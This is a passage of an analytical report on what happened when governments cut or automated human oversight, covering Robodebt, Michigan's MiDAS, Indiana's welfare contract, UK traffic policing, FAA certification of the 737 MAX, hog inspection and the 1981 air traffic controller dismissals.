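The government changed course within months of the cuts. The Spokesman-Review reported that by August 2025 the National Weather Service had permission to hire hundreds of people, but only a handful of vacancies had appeared on the federal jobs site. The permission eventually covered up to 450 posts and let the service skip some of the usual hiring steps. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that even before the cuts, hiring had taken about five months, nearly twice the 80-day standard.

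*Storm Season Is Here and the National Weather Service Is Short-Handed* (Dance, Jones and Graff, 2026) reported in May that the service had hired more than 200 meteorologists and hydrologists in six months and made offers to another 206 people. If everyone accepted, the total would be about 72% of the number who left in the first four months of 2025. Filling all 450 posts would bring it to 80%. Neither figure allows for people who left later, so the net recovery is smaller. In July the service was still trying to fill hundreds of posts, according to *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (CBS News, 2026). By then, more than a year after the main departures, it had not returned to its earlier strength.

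Most of the posts were entry-level, but dozens of senior meteorologists had left, so staff numbers can recover years before experience does. The *2026 Report to the United States Congress* (2026) on NOAA describes the remaining staff as taking on double and sometimes triple responsibilities. That leaves them less time to teach recruits, and a recruit with nobody to ask has more reason to accept the computer's forecast.

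This was also a fairly easy case. About 87% of the staff remained in April 2025, and an official told Congress in 2026 that every forecast office was still operating, perhaps partly because the law requires the agency to prove that service won't decline before it closes one. Universities were still training meteorologists, and private companies still employed them. A service that had let nearly all its forecasters go because the models seemed to work well enough alone would have to rebuild without most of that help.

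## What happened when software replaced benefit investigators and caseworkers?

A benefits agency that wrongly accuses someone of owing money may never find out, because the person may pay without disputing it. Catching these errors therefore depends largely on whether someone inside the agency checks the case first. Australia, Michigan and Indiana each handed much of this work to software or a contractor, and courts and inquiries later examined what went wrong.

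### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australians on income support must report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in it. Some people report too little, by mistake or on purpose. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payment agency Centrelink, used to look for these people by comparing their reports with the annual wages their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch was only a reason to investigate. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to provide detailed pay information.

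Reviewing mismatched records took a lot of staff time. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a reprint of the overview by the royal commission into the scheme, says that officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches. An internal email from November 2014 put that year's capacity at about 30,000 reviews, compared with 260,000 people whose records didn't match. The email, which appears in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), proposed calculating debts automatically "without verification from employers".

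The resulting scheme, which became known as Robodebt, began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. It worked like this:

1. Software compared a person's annual wages with the earnings they had reported.
2. If the two didn't match, DHS wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the annual figure, the software spread the wages evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
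4. Wherever these averaged earnings were too high for the benefit the person had received, the software recorded an overpayment.
5. DHS demanded the money back, sometimes with a 10% penalty, and could send debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

### How averaging invents a debt

Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rules are more complicated.) A student earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims no benefit. The job then ends. For the other 13 fortnights, the student earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives $500 each time.

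The software sees annual wages of $13,000 and divides them by 26 fortnights:

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $300 |

The averaged earnings are $400 above the limit, so the benefit due falls by $200. Over 13 fortnights, a student who owes nothing builds up a supposed debt of $2,600, or $2,860 with the penalty.

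An officer who asked for pay records would have seen that the wages stopped before the benefit began. The software would have caught this too if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to report the financial year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the royal commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

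### What DHS removed

The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. DHS deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters, and officers had instructions to send people back to the website. Recipients now had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

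The department had been losing staff for years. Nadine Flood, national secretary of the public sector union, told a Senate committee that budget cuts had removed 5,000 jobs and that the decision to remove human oversight was "absolutely based on the desire to save money" (Crikey, 2017). A later minister, from the former opposition party, said in the Department of Social Services' *3,000 Staffing Boost for Services Australia* that the agency had lost more than 3,800 frontline staff. Both speakers had an interest in a high figure, and neither figure is a count of compliance officers. But the figures suggest that staff cuts and automation each made the other more attractive.

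The scheme also created work, because the website worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions from 2014 to 2017, testified that the debt team used to explain each debt but that these explanations were now missing. According to The QLDR's *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, Baker also said that staff received no training in reviewing the new decisions. The union told Government News that managers had moved some experienced officers off complex cases and brought in inexperienced ones. DHS maintained that it had enough trained staff.

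### Warnings from staff

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 a policy official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit law, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that DHS already had the power to get the information from employers. Lawyers at Social Services gave a similar but more cautious opinion in December. Tenille Collins, a compliance official at DHS, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

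Officers who handled the cases objected too. In January 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to the head of DHS to say the department was raising debts that didn't exist. The Canberra Times reports that nobody listened and that Taylor resigned in July. Another officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, says a team leader responded to similar objections in mid-2016 by offering a choice between continuing the work, asking for a transfer or leaving the public service. Blake is suing the government, which denies receiving her concerns about the scheme's lawfulness (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

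The Canberra Times reported that in a union survey, more than two-thirds of staff said they had been worried before the scheme started. After a scheme becomes a scandal, people may remember having more foresight than they did, but this doesn't affect the written warnings.

Some senior officials concealed the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson of the Department of Social Services intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that year that the scheme followed the law.

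The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* reports that the Ombudsman also found that about 20% of people who received a first letter owed nothing, a rate similar to that of the old manual process. That figure counts only people who managed to supply more information. When someone did not reply, an officer under the old process could ask the employer, whereas the new software averaged the person's wages, and the 20% excludes any resulting errors.

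### Five years to stop, eleven to compensate

The tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly set aside averaged debts. DHS corrected those cases but kept averaging. It changed course only after two people took it to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government announced the end of the practice on 19 November 2019, five years after the first internal advice and almost three years after the press began to report false debts. DHS told staff to investigate further before deciding that anyone owed money, according to SBS News' *Centrelink halts 'extraordinary mess' robo-debt scheme targeting welfare recipients*.

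The government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action for $112 million, but that settlement did not account for evidence the royal commission uncovered later. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that a judge approved another $475 million for about 125,000 people in June 2026. The article put the scheme's total cost at more than $2.4 billion. The original package was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. Victims were due to receive the new compensation before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

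Staffing recovered more slowly than the law. In November 2023, four years after averaging ended, the government announced 3,000 new frontline staff at a cost of $228 million, according to InDaily's *Centrelink staff boost after robodebt royal commission* (2023). Even with the new staff, the agency had over 3,000 fewer people than the 37,000 it employed in 2011–12, according to the Department of Social Services' *3,000 extra staff to help Services Australia*. The new staff were meant to shorten telephone queues and speed up claims, so the announcement is weak evidence that the government rebuilt the investigation teams.

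The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended, among its 57 recommendations, that the agency consult frontline staff properly on new programmes, that senior managers spend time in frontline roles, and that a study consider whether the agency should have its own training college. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The government says in the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* that managers now consult frontline staff on new programmes and use their knowledge in training.

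### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Human adjudicators at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. The University of Michigan (2024) attributes the move to automation to financial pressure. The recession pushed unemployment above 15%, the state cut $3 billion in spending between 2009 and 2011, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. In 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which state officials said saved money and rooted out fraud. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced the human adjudicators.

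MiDAS looked for signs of fraud and sent questions to people's online accounts. According to a class action, many people never saw the questions, and the software then made findings against them. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* cites records showing that MiDAS also had trouble importing data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed. The system ran this way for nearly two years without active human oversight.

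Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state then re-examined some of them and found that 93% of those fraud findings were wrong. People often quote this error rate without saying what it measures. Government Technology reports that at least 20,000 people were falsely accused, which implies that the state had re-examined roughly 21,500 cases or more, about 40% of the total. The error rate may have been different in the rest.

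The figure also covers only cases that the computer decided, and there is no comparable figure for the adjudicators the computer replaced. A person wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money, since an honest mistake can also cause an overpayment. But a wrong fraud finding is serious even then, because Michigan fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars.

The warnings that changed policy came mostly from outside the agency. A local television station ran a series of reports on people wrongly accused, and lawyers sued in 2015. That autumn the agency said employees would start double-checking the software's findings, according to FOX 17 (2016). In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the agency to stop collecting money from people it had already accused until its staff had reviewed each case individually and confirmed the finding, the Associated Press (2017) reported.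 The University of Michigan says the accused waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

Michigan later worked to rebuild both its software and its staff. The agency's director, Julia Dale, told the state auditor that a $78 million replacement for MiDAS was under way (Dale (2023)). The agency also created a fraud bureau led by an attorney. Its fraud crackdown had led to charges against 162 people and 90 convictions, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

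Human review fell behind during the pandemic, when claims and fraud both surged. According to a state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site, the agency closed nearly all of 300,000 fraud referrals after a manual review between January 2020 and December 2022. About 800,000 fraud investigations were still open at the end of that period. An agency that requires human decisions needs either enough staff for its busiest year or a way to decide which cases can wait.

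### Indiana's call centres

Indiana automated the start of the process, deciding who should get help. People applying for food stamps or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, used to deal with caseworkers in local offices. Under a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract, a group of companies led by IBM took over processing and let people apply through call centres, online or by fax (Louisville Public Media, 2017).

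Applicants soon complained of long waits and lost documents. The state identified dozens of problems, including excessive delays and high staff turnover, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices*. In October 2009, less than three years into the contract, the state dismissed IBM.

Indiana did not return to its old system. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Critics* reported at the time that the state would keep other private contractors while it built a "hybrid" system, which brought back local staff alongside the new technology. The old contractors' knowledge and equipment were still available, so the state could change the system without starting over.

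The hybrid cost more than the original plan, and Indiana and IBM spent a decade arguing over who should pay.

| Date | Stage of the dispute |
|---|---|
| October 2009 | Indiana cancels the contract |
| 2010 | Indiana and IBM sue each other |
| July 2012 | Trial judge rules mainly for IBM |
| March 2016 | Indiana Supreme Court finds that IBM's breaches were serious enough to count as a material breach |
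| August 2017 | Trial court sets damages |
| June 2019 | Supreme Court upholds $128 million in damages, less nearly $50 million the state owed IBM |

In 2012 the judge blamed "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition", according to Law360's *IBM Wins Battle Over $1.4B Ind. Welfare Contract* (2012). The higher court overturned the finding on breach, but that did not vindicate the original policy. In 2019 the damages depended partly on whether the hybrid was "essentially the same" as what IBM had promised. Case Clips (2019), a digest by the state's court service, notes that one justice dissented in part on this point. If local staff were a major addition, IBM was in effect paying for a better system than the one Indiana had ordered. The rulings were about money, so they are poor evidence of how well the hybrid served applicants.

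### Bad rules, bad software or missing people?

Robodebt would have done most of its harm even with flawless software, because its central rule was wrong. Before the website opened, DHS ran a manual version. Having staff handle the cases did little good, because they had to follow the same rule and rely on the annual wage data when people didn't respond.

Still, when officers had to check every case, a bad rule could reach only 20,000 or 30,000 people a year. From September 2016, the automated system sent 20,000 letters a week. Under the old process, officers could also ask an employer for the missing facts, and doing so would have exposed many false debts before anyone received a demand.

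The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2017) thought that better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of Robodebt's problems. That is surely true of some of them, such as the software counting the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Fortnightly earnings data would have helped even more, because the software would have had no reason to average earnings and might have been more accurate than a tired officer working from payslips. But the tax office's records for the years in question were annual, so the honest options were to ask employers or leave the cases alone.

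The reply is stronger for Michigan, where the import fault was an ordinary software error, but someone still had to notice it. Testing a system like MiDAS means comparing its decisions with correct ones, and the adjudicators it replaces are the people best able to say what a correct decision looks like. An agency that dismisses them before the comparison is complete loses its best way of checking the software. In Indiana, by contrast, the main complaints were about delays and lost paperwork. Better document handling would have helped, but so would a caseworker who could sort out a missing form immediately.

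In Australia, experienced staff remained and saw what was wrong, but managers didn't act on their warnings. The Australian Public Service Commission investigated officials' conduct and found that almost all of those it investigated had failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged. Preserving oversight capacity therefore requires both keeping skilled people and giving them the authority to stop a bad decision, or at least a route to someone outside the chain of command who can.

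None of the three cases shows that staff had forgotten how to do the work, and staff had not been away from it for long. Michigan and Australia both ordered staff back to work on new cases soon after deciding to make the change. Correcting old cases was much harder. At the 2014 rate of 30,000 reviews a year, Australia's DHS would have needed eight months to check one week's letters by hand. The government avoided that work by cancelling every debt that relied on averaging, including those of people who might have owed something.

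## What happened to traffic policing, inspection and certification when checks were automated or delegated?

Australia removed its benefit investigators from most cases within about a year, so people could compare the old process with the new one. Traffic officers, aircraft certifiers and meat inspectors gave up their work more gradually, some of it over half a century, and all three professions still exist. This makes the decline harder to date and its effects harder to measure.

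### Fewer traffic officers, more cameras

In 1966, about 15–20% of British police officers worked in traffic. Norbury (2020), in *Roads policing and its contribution to road safety*, puts the share at 7% in 1998 and about 4% in 2019. In England and Wales, the number of specialist traffic officers fell from 7,104 in 2005 to 4,356 in 2014, according to Cycling UK's *MPs back CTC's calls on road traffic law enforcement*.

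The Home Office then changed its definitions, so later figures form a separate series. RAC's *Number of roads policing officers falls by more than 1,000* gives two versions of the new series, a wider count that includes officers who work with speed-camera partnerships and a narrower one that covers only traffic units. The 2026 figures come from Cousens's *Traffic cops numbers continue to fall* (2026) and Police Professional's *Traffic officer numbers fall to lowest level in at least a decade* (2026).

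| Year | Wider count | Traffic units only |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,237 | 5,005 |
| 2019 | 4,276 | – |
| 2025 | 4,149 | 3,889 |
| 2026 | 4,143 | 3,765 |

*Officers in England and Wales. The 2019 figure is Norbury's, from a nearly identical count.*

In the latest year the traffic units lost 124 officers, but the wider count fell by only six. Most of those officers probably moved to other roads jobs, or their forces recorded them differently.

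Cameras meanwhile took over speed enforcement. Norbury reports that in 2017–18 most forces detected about 95% of speeding offences by camera. *Roads Policing: Not optional*, a 2020 report by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, shows that enforcement developed differently where it still needed an officer.

| Enforcement | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | about 1.49 million (2011) | 2.11 million (2018) | +41% |
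| Hand-held phone tickets | 162,400 (2011) | 38,600 (2017) | −76% |
| Seat-belt tickets | 86,300 (2013) | 21,600 (2018) | −75% |
| Breath tests | 425,325 (2015) | 320,988 (2018) | −25% |

*Figures from HMICFRS; the 2011 speeding total follows from its percentage.*

In 2006 the House of Commons transport committee warned that cameras could not deal with drink-driving or unworn seat belts, according to *MPs say speed cameras must not replace traffic police*. Some newer cameras do photograph phones and seat belts, and one study that Norbury cites found drivers 32% less likely to use a phone at the wheel after Saudi Arabia installed them. But someone still has to stop drivers to check them for drink or drugs, or to inspect a lorry's brakes and driving-hours records.

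### What the inspectorate found

The inspectors visited seven of the 43 forces in late 2019. West Midlands and London impressed them. Some of the other forces had let traffic officers retire or transfer without replacing them or planning who would take over their skills. One supervisor said the unit's officers had served about two and a half years on average.

The decline was clearest in the policing of lorries. Several forces could no longer competently enforce the rules on heavy goods vehicles after the officers who understood those rules left. Less experienced officers joked that they "only stop vehicles we can see over". One force ran no focused enforcement against lorries, although it estimated that more than 6,000 a day passed through its area, which included a large port. Lorries were involved in 28% of the collisions on motorways and trunk roads that killed or seriously injured someone.

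Several forces had adopted a "whole-force" approach, in which every officer was supposed to enforce traffic law. In practice, the patrol officers who answer emergency calls seldom received briefings on it. Some new officers finished their two-year probation without arresting a drunk driver, and so had never acquired the skill.

### Cameras or budget cuts?

Between 2012/13 and 2019/20, spending on roads policing fell by about 34% after inflation, or roughly £120 million, while total police spending fell by about 6.1%. HMICFRS mentions an inflation adjustment only for the first figure. If the second is unadjusted, the real fall in total spending was nearer 16%, still only about half the percentage cut to roads policing. A shortage of money therefore doesn't explain why forces cut roads policing so deeply.

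After 2019, a national recruitment programme raised total officer numbers to a record 147,745 in March 2024, according to the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026), but traffic policing did not recover. Neighbourhood policing grew by 22% in the year to March 2026, supported by a government guarantee and dedicated funding that traffic policing did not have.

Cameras cannot be the main cause of the long decline, because Britain began using them only in the early 1990s and the traffic share had more than halved by 1998. They may have made later cuts easier to accept, since chief constables could point to a rising number of speeding tickets. Comparing forces would help to test whether cameras displaced officers. If they did, the five forces whose speeding detections all came from cameras in 2017–18 should have cut their traffic units more than the two forces where fewer than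 2% did.

The inspectors found that forces set staff levels by the money available and expected traffic units to "lose their fair share", with little idea of what work needed doing. This evidence suggests that traffic policing declined mainly because forces gave it low priority when budgets were cut, and that cameras probably helped to hide the decline.

### Did the roads become more dangerous?

Road deaths in England and Wales had fallen for decades, then rose from 1,541 in 2013 to 1,624 in 2018. The rise was small and has many possible causes, and police changed how they recorded serious injuries in 2016, so neither the death nor the injury figures can establish whether changes in traffic policing affected road safety.

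Data on individual offences are more useful. As seat-belt tickets fell by three-quarters, the share of car occupants killed who had not worn a belt rose from just under 20% to just under 26%. Speeding enforcement grew, and speeding became a factor in a smaller share of serious collisions. Both trends fit the view that enforcement matters. The evidence on phones fits less well, because collisions involving them stayed broadly stable while tickets fell by 76%. However, police often can't tell whether a driver was using a phone.

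Police carried out 104,000 fewer breath tests in 2018 than in 2015 but caught almost as many people. The share of drivers who failed or refused rose from 11.9% to 15.2%, which works out to about 50,600 drivers in 2015 and 48,800 in 2018. HMICFRS took the higher share as a sign that drink-driving may have increased, but officers with less time may instead have tested the most obvious suspects.

Research from other countries gives firmer support. Norbury's review of more than 100 studies finds that extra enforcement reduces collisions. Some of the literature reports a 23–31% reduction in collisions causing injury. In theory, the relationship is S-shaped. At very low levels of policing, small changes make no difference because drivers don't notice them. Past a tipping point, drivers start to expect to be caught and collisions fall, until further policing has no added effect.

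If the curve is right, cuts to enforcement will be harder to reverse. A force near the bottom of the curve can keep cutting officers without visible harm. When it starts to rebuild, the first few officers it adds will have no measurable effect, so they will look like a waste of money.

### Attempts to rebuild

HMICFRS found that one force had disbanded its traffic unit, then recognised that local officers had become "largely de-skilled" and started to reverse the decision. The initial increase in staff was modest, and the elected commissioner who oversaw the force admitted to "a gap in understanding exactly what will be needed".

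The inspectorate wanted ministers to require every local police plan to cover the roads. The Home Office replied that this had to be balanced against local autonomy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*. London was one of the inspectorate's two good examples, but in July 2026 its police force was considering whether to disband its roads and transport command to save money, according to Police Professional's *MPS considers restructuring roads policing unit amid budget pressures* (2026). Hauliers had already asked for confirmation that the knowledge in the force's commercial vehicle unit would be kept after a reorganisation due in February, Motor Transport reported.

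The cameras need upkeep too. A BBC investigation found that nearly half of fixed speed cameras were not working, according to Police Professional's *Failure to reduce road deaths linked to police cuts* (2022).

### Aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before American airlines can fly it, but the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. Delegating this work weakens the regulator much as automating it would. Its engineers get less practice at analysing designs, and its recruits have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from. With delegation, however, the expertise still exists at the company, and the agency could in principle regain some of it by hiring.

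The process has four main steps:

1. The manufacturer writes certification plans, which list the rules each part of the aircraft must meet and the tests or calculations that will prove it.
2. The FAA decides which plans to check itself and which to delegate.
3. For the delegated plans, authorised company employees examine the evidence and approve it on the FAA's behalf.
4. The FAA supervises these employees and issues the final certificate.

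The FAA used to appoint the individual engineers who did certification work on its behalf, and they reported to the agency. A 2005 rule let large manufacturers select and manage them instead. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

A system on the aircraft called MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. False readings from a single sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 189 and 157 people.

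An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently, and had assigned too few specialists to the 737 Max. The New York Times had reported in July that two engineers with about 50 years' combined experience left the FAA's Boeing office midway through the project. One of their replacements had little background in flight controls, and the other had finished a master's degree three years earlier.

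Better expertise alone would not have been enough. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, describes FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists, for example over protecting the rudder cables from engine debris. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists Boeing's influence over its regulator among the House report's five main themes, alongside commercial pressure, faulty design assumptions, concealment and conflicts of interest among the company's representatives. In January 2020, however, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary had found the delegation system effective and warned against dismantling it.

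### What the 2020 law restored

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Whistleblowers from the FAA and the industry helped shape it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems, gives the FAA a say in who acts on its behalf, and restricts the agency from delegating certification of new or unusual critical features until it has reviewed them. It also authorised money to recruit engineers, software specialists and experts on how pilots respond to failures.

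The FAA took back powers it had delegated to Boeing faster than it rebuilt its staff and its expertise in judging designs. In November 2019 it stopped Boeing from certifying individual new 737 MAX aircraft as safe to fly and sent its own inspectors to do it. By early 2023 the agency had 107 staff overseeing Boeing, up from 82. Taking back all the delegated work was never realistic, because it would have taken about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion, as the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators in 2019.

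In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had left out the bolts that held it. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design, but it showed that extra staff had not fixed oversight of Boeing as a whole. The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, said the agency had been "too hands-off", relying on audits of paperwork instead of inspections. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying some individual aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. This keeps the inspectors in practice and lets the agency compare their results with Boeing's.

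### Meat inspection

Under traditional American inspection, up to seven federal inspectors stand along a fast hog-slaughter line. They look at each carcass, feel the organs and cut into lymph nodes to find disease. From the late 1990s the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) ran a pilot in which plant employees sorted out the diseased and damaged animals first. A 2019 FSIS rule opened a similar system to all plants that slaughter market hogs. The new system needs at most three federal inspectors on the line, though others check records and hygiene elsewhere in the plant. FSIS argued that this would make inspection more effective and use its staff better.

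In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the law required government inspectors to examine carcasses themselves, not just watch plant employees do it. The ruling protected a minimum of government inspection that a budget decision could not remove. FSIS put an inspector back at the end of the slaughter line, and the same court accepted the revised pilot in 2002.

The evaluations were weak. In 2013 the Agriculture Department's inspector general found that in 15 years FSIS had not properly assessed whether the hog pilot improved food safety. Three of the ten hog plants with the most recorded violations were in the pilot, although only five plants took part. This may not mean that the pilot plants performed worse, because large plants have more to inspect and off-line inspectors with more time may record more faults. The Government Accountability Office pointed out the same year that five plants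 were too few to represent the industry. FSIS's own evaluation in 2014 found that the pilot plants performed about as well as comparable ones.

The next lawsuit challenged the 2019 rule's removal of the speed limit of 1,106 hogs an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. In 2021 a federal court in Minnesota restored the limit because the department had ignored the danger to plant workers. The court left the rest of the system in place, so its ruling did not bring inspectors back to the line.

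FSIS tried again in February 2026 with *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026), which proposed that plants set their own speed as long as they keep their processes under control, and that inspectors may slow the line when they judge that control is slipping. The Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) objected that the standard was vague and had no matching safeguards. The Meat Institute, an industry group, replied in *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* that inspectors could still slow or stop any line. This is true, but an inspector needs experience to recognise a problem at high speed and confidence to halt an expensive operation.

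A second rule reduced the hands-on work itself. Since 20 July 2026, nobody in a hog plant has had to routinely cut lymph nodes or feel organs. FSIS reasoned that it condemns few carcasses and that the checks are not needed for food safety. There is a good case for the change, since European food-safety scientists advised in 2011 that handling and cutting can spread bacteria between carcasses. Inspectors may still cut when they suspect disease, according to The National Provisioner's *FSIS final rule shifts swine post-mortem inspection to a primarily visual model* (2026). But they will do so rarely, and new inspectors may never get much practice.

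### Which loss was hardest to see?

The FAA's loss of expertise was probably the hardest to detect. The agency kept its engineering posts filled and continued to certify aircraft, so the usual measures of a regulator's output looked healthy. Its engineers couldn't explain MCAS, but someone would have had to ask them about it to find that out.

Traffic policing at least had an annual headcount, but it overstated how much policing was done on the roads. In some forces, roads officers told HMICFRS that they spent only 20% of their time there. Recorded offences were also misleading, because they fall when police stop looking, even if drivers offend as often as before. MPs on the transport committee therefore looked at offences that police always record, such as causing death by dangerous driving, and found in 2016 that these had not fallen with the rest.

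Certification is the only one of the three areas where investigators can connect weaker oversight to particular deaths, and even there Boeing's design errors came first. The 737 MAX crashes don't prove that delegation made flying more dangerous overall, since American airlines had only one passenger death in an accident between early 2009 and the first MAX crash. On the roads, the seat-belt figures are the best sign of harm. Nobody can say whether meat became more or less safe, because FSIS changed the inspection system before it had collected the data needed to tell.

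## How long does it take to rebuild a workforce that has been dismissed?

The FAA could not realistically hire the 10,000 people it would have needed to take back all its delegated certification work. But in August 1981 it lost roughly that many air traffic controllers within three days and had to replace them. FAA researchers and Congress's auditors documented the recovery in detail.

The controllers were dismissed for striking, not replaced by machines, and they were in full practice until the day they walked out. The case therefore shows how long rebuilding takes, but not how fast skill decays under automation.

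### The dismissals

Members of the air traffic controllers' union went on strike on 3 August 1981 for higher pay and a four-day week, although federal law forbade them to strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed those who stayed out. The FAA's retrospective study, *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998), counts 10,438 strikers and 4,669 controllers still available for work.

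Counts of the controllers lost differ. The FAA had to replace about 11,500 people, according to one chapter of the same study, while former controller Rob Mark puts the number of dismissals at 11,435 in *ATC* (Mark, 2026). The agency had 16,244 controllers just before the strike, so if 4,669 remained, 11,575 had gone. The higher figures are closer to the total loss.

The loss of experience was worse. *Serious Problems Concerning the Air Traffic Control Work Force* (1986), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that the number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,205 to about 3,400. A fully qualified controller can work every position in an area of airspace, while a trainee can work only some.

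### Keeping the aircraft moving

Supervisors and military controllers filled in alongside the controllers who had stayed. The FAA also imposed limits that cut air traffic by about 20%, and it merged its 721 high-altitude and cruising sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers divide between them, into 558. Merging sectors reduced the number of controllers needed but gave each one more airspace to watch.

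The agency lifted the last of the special limits in December 1983, long before it had replaced its experienced staff. The traffic figures come from GAO's *Serious Problems Continue to Trouble the Air Traffic Control Work Force* (1989).

| Fiscal year | Flight operations (millions) | Fully qualified controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 66.7 | 13,205 (before the strike) |
| 1982 | 59.6 | – |
| 1985 | 71.4 | 8,315 |
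| 1988 | 80.4 | 9,858 |

By 1988, controllers were handling about 21% more traffic with 25% fewer fully qualified people. Even counting the trainees who did some of the work, operations per controller had risen by about 36%. Overtime made up for part of the staff shortage, rising from 377,000 hours in 1980 to 908,000 in 1985. The FAA told Congress in 1984 that moderate overtime was cheaper than returning to the old staffing levels.

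In January 1982 the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, judged that the system was as safe as before the strike, but said the FAA should keep limiting traffic until it had enough qualified staff. When GAO asked it to look again, using data from 1985, the foundation concluded that the system was no longer as safe. In 1989 it called the system "not unsafe" but said the safety margin was less than desirable. These were expert judgements based heavily on staff surveys, not measurements of accident risk. They suggest that the reduced service protected passengers in the first months, and that the safety margin shrank because traffic recovered faster than the controller workforce.

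### How many recruits make one controller?

Before the strike, a controller took four to five years on average to qualify fully. The government then waived a rule about how long staff had to spend in each pay grade, which cut the time roughly in half. Recruits first had to pass a screening course at the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City, and then learn the local airspace at the facility where they would work, under the eye of a qualified controller. Many failed at each stage, so

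recruits needed per controller = 1 ÷ (share passing the academy × share of graduates who qualify on the job).

For New York, *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986) reports that only 58% of recruits hired since the strike had passed the academy. Managers at the New York Center, which handles aircraft cruising between airports, estimated that they then lost 59% of the graduates sent to them. The terminal radar facility, which guides aircraft near the New York airports, lost 17%.

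| Facility | Pass the academy | Graduates who qualify | Recruits per controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Center | 58% | 41% | 4.2 |
| All centres | 58% | 65% | 2.7 |
| New York terminal radar | 58% | 83% | 2.1 |
| All terminals | 58% | 85% | 2.0 |

*Calculated from GAO's figures, assuming that each facility received typical academy graduates.*

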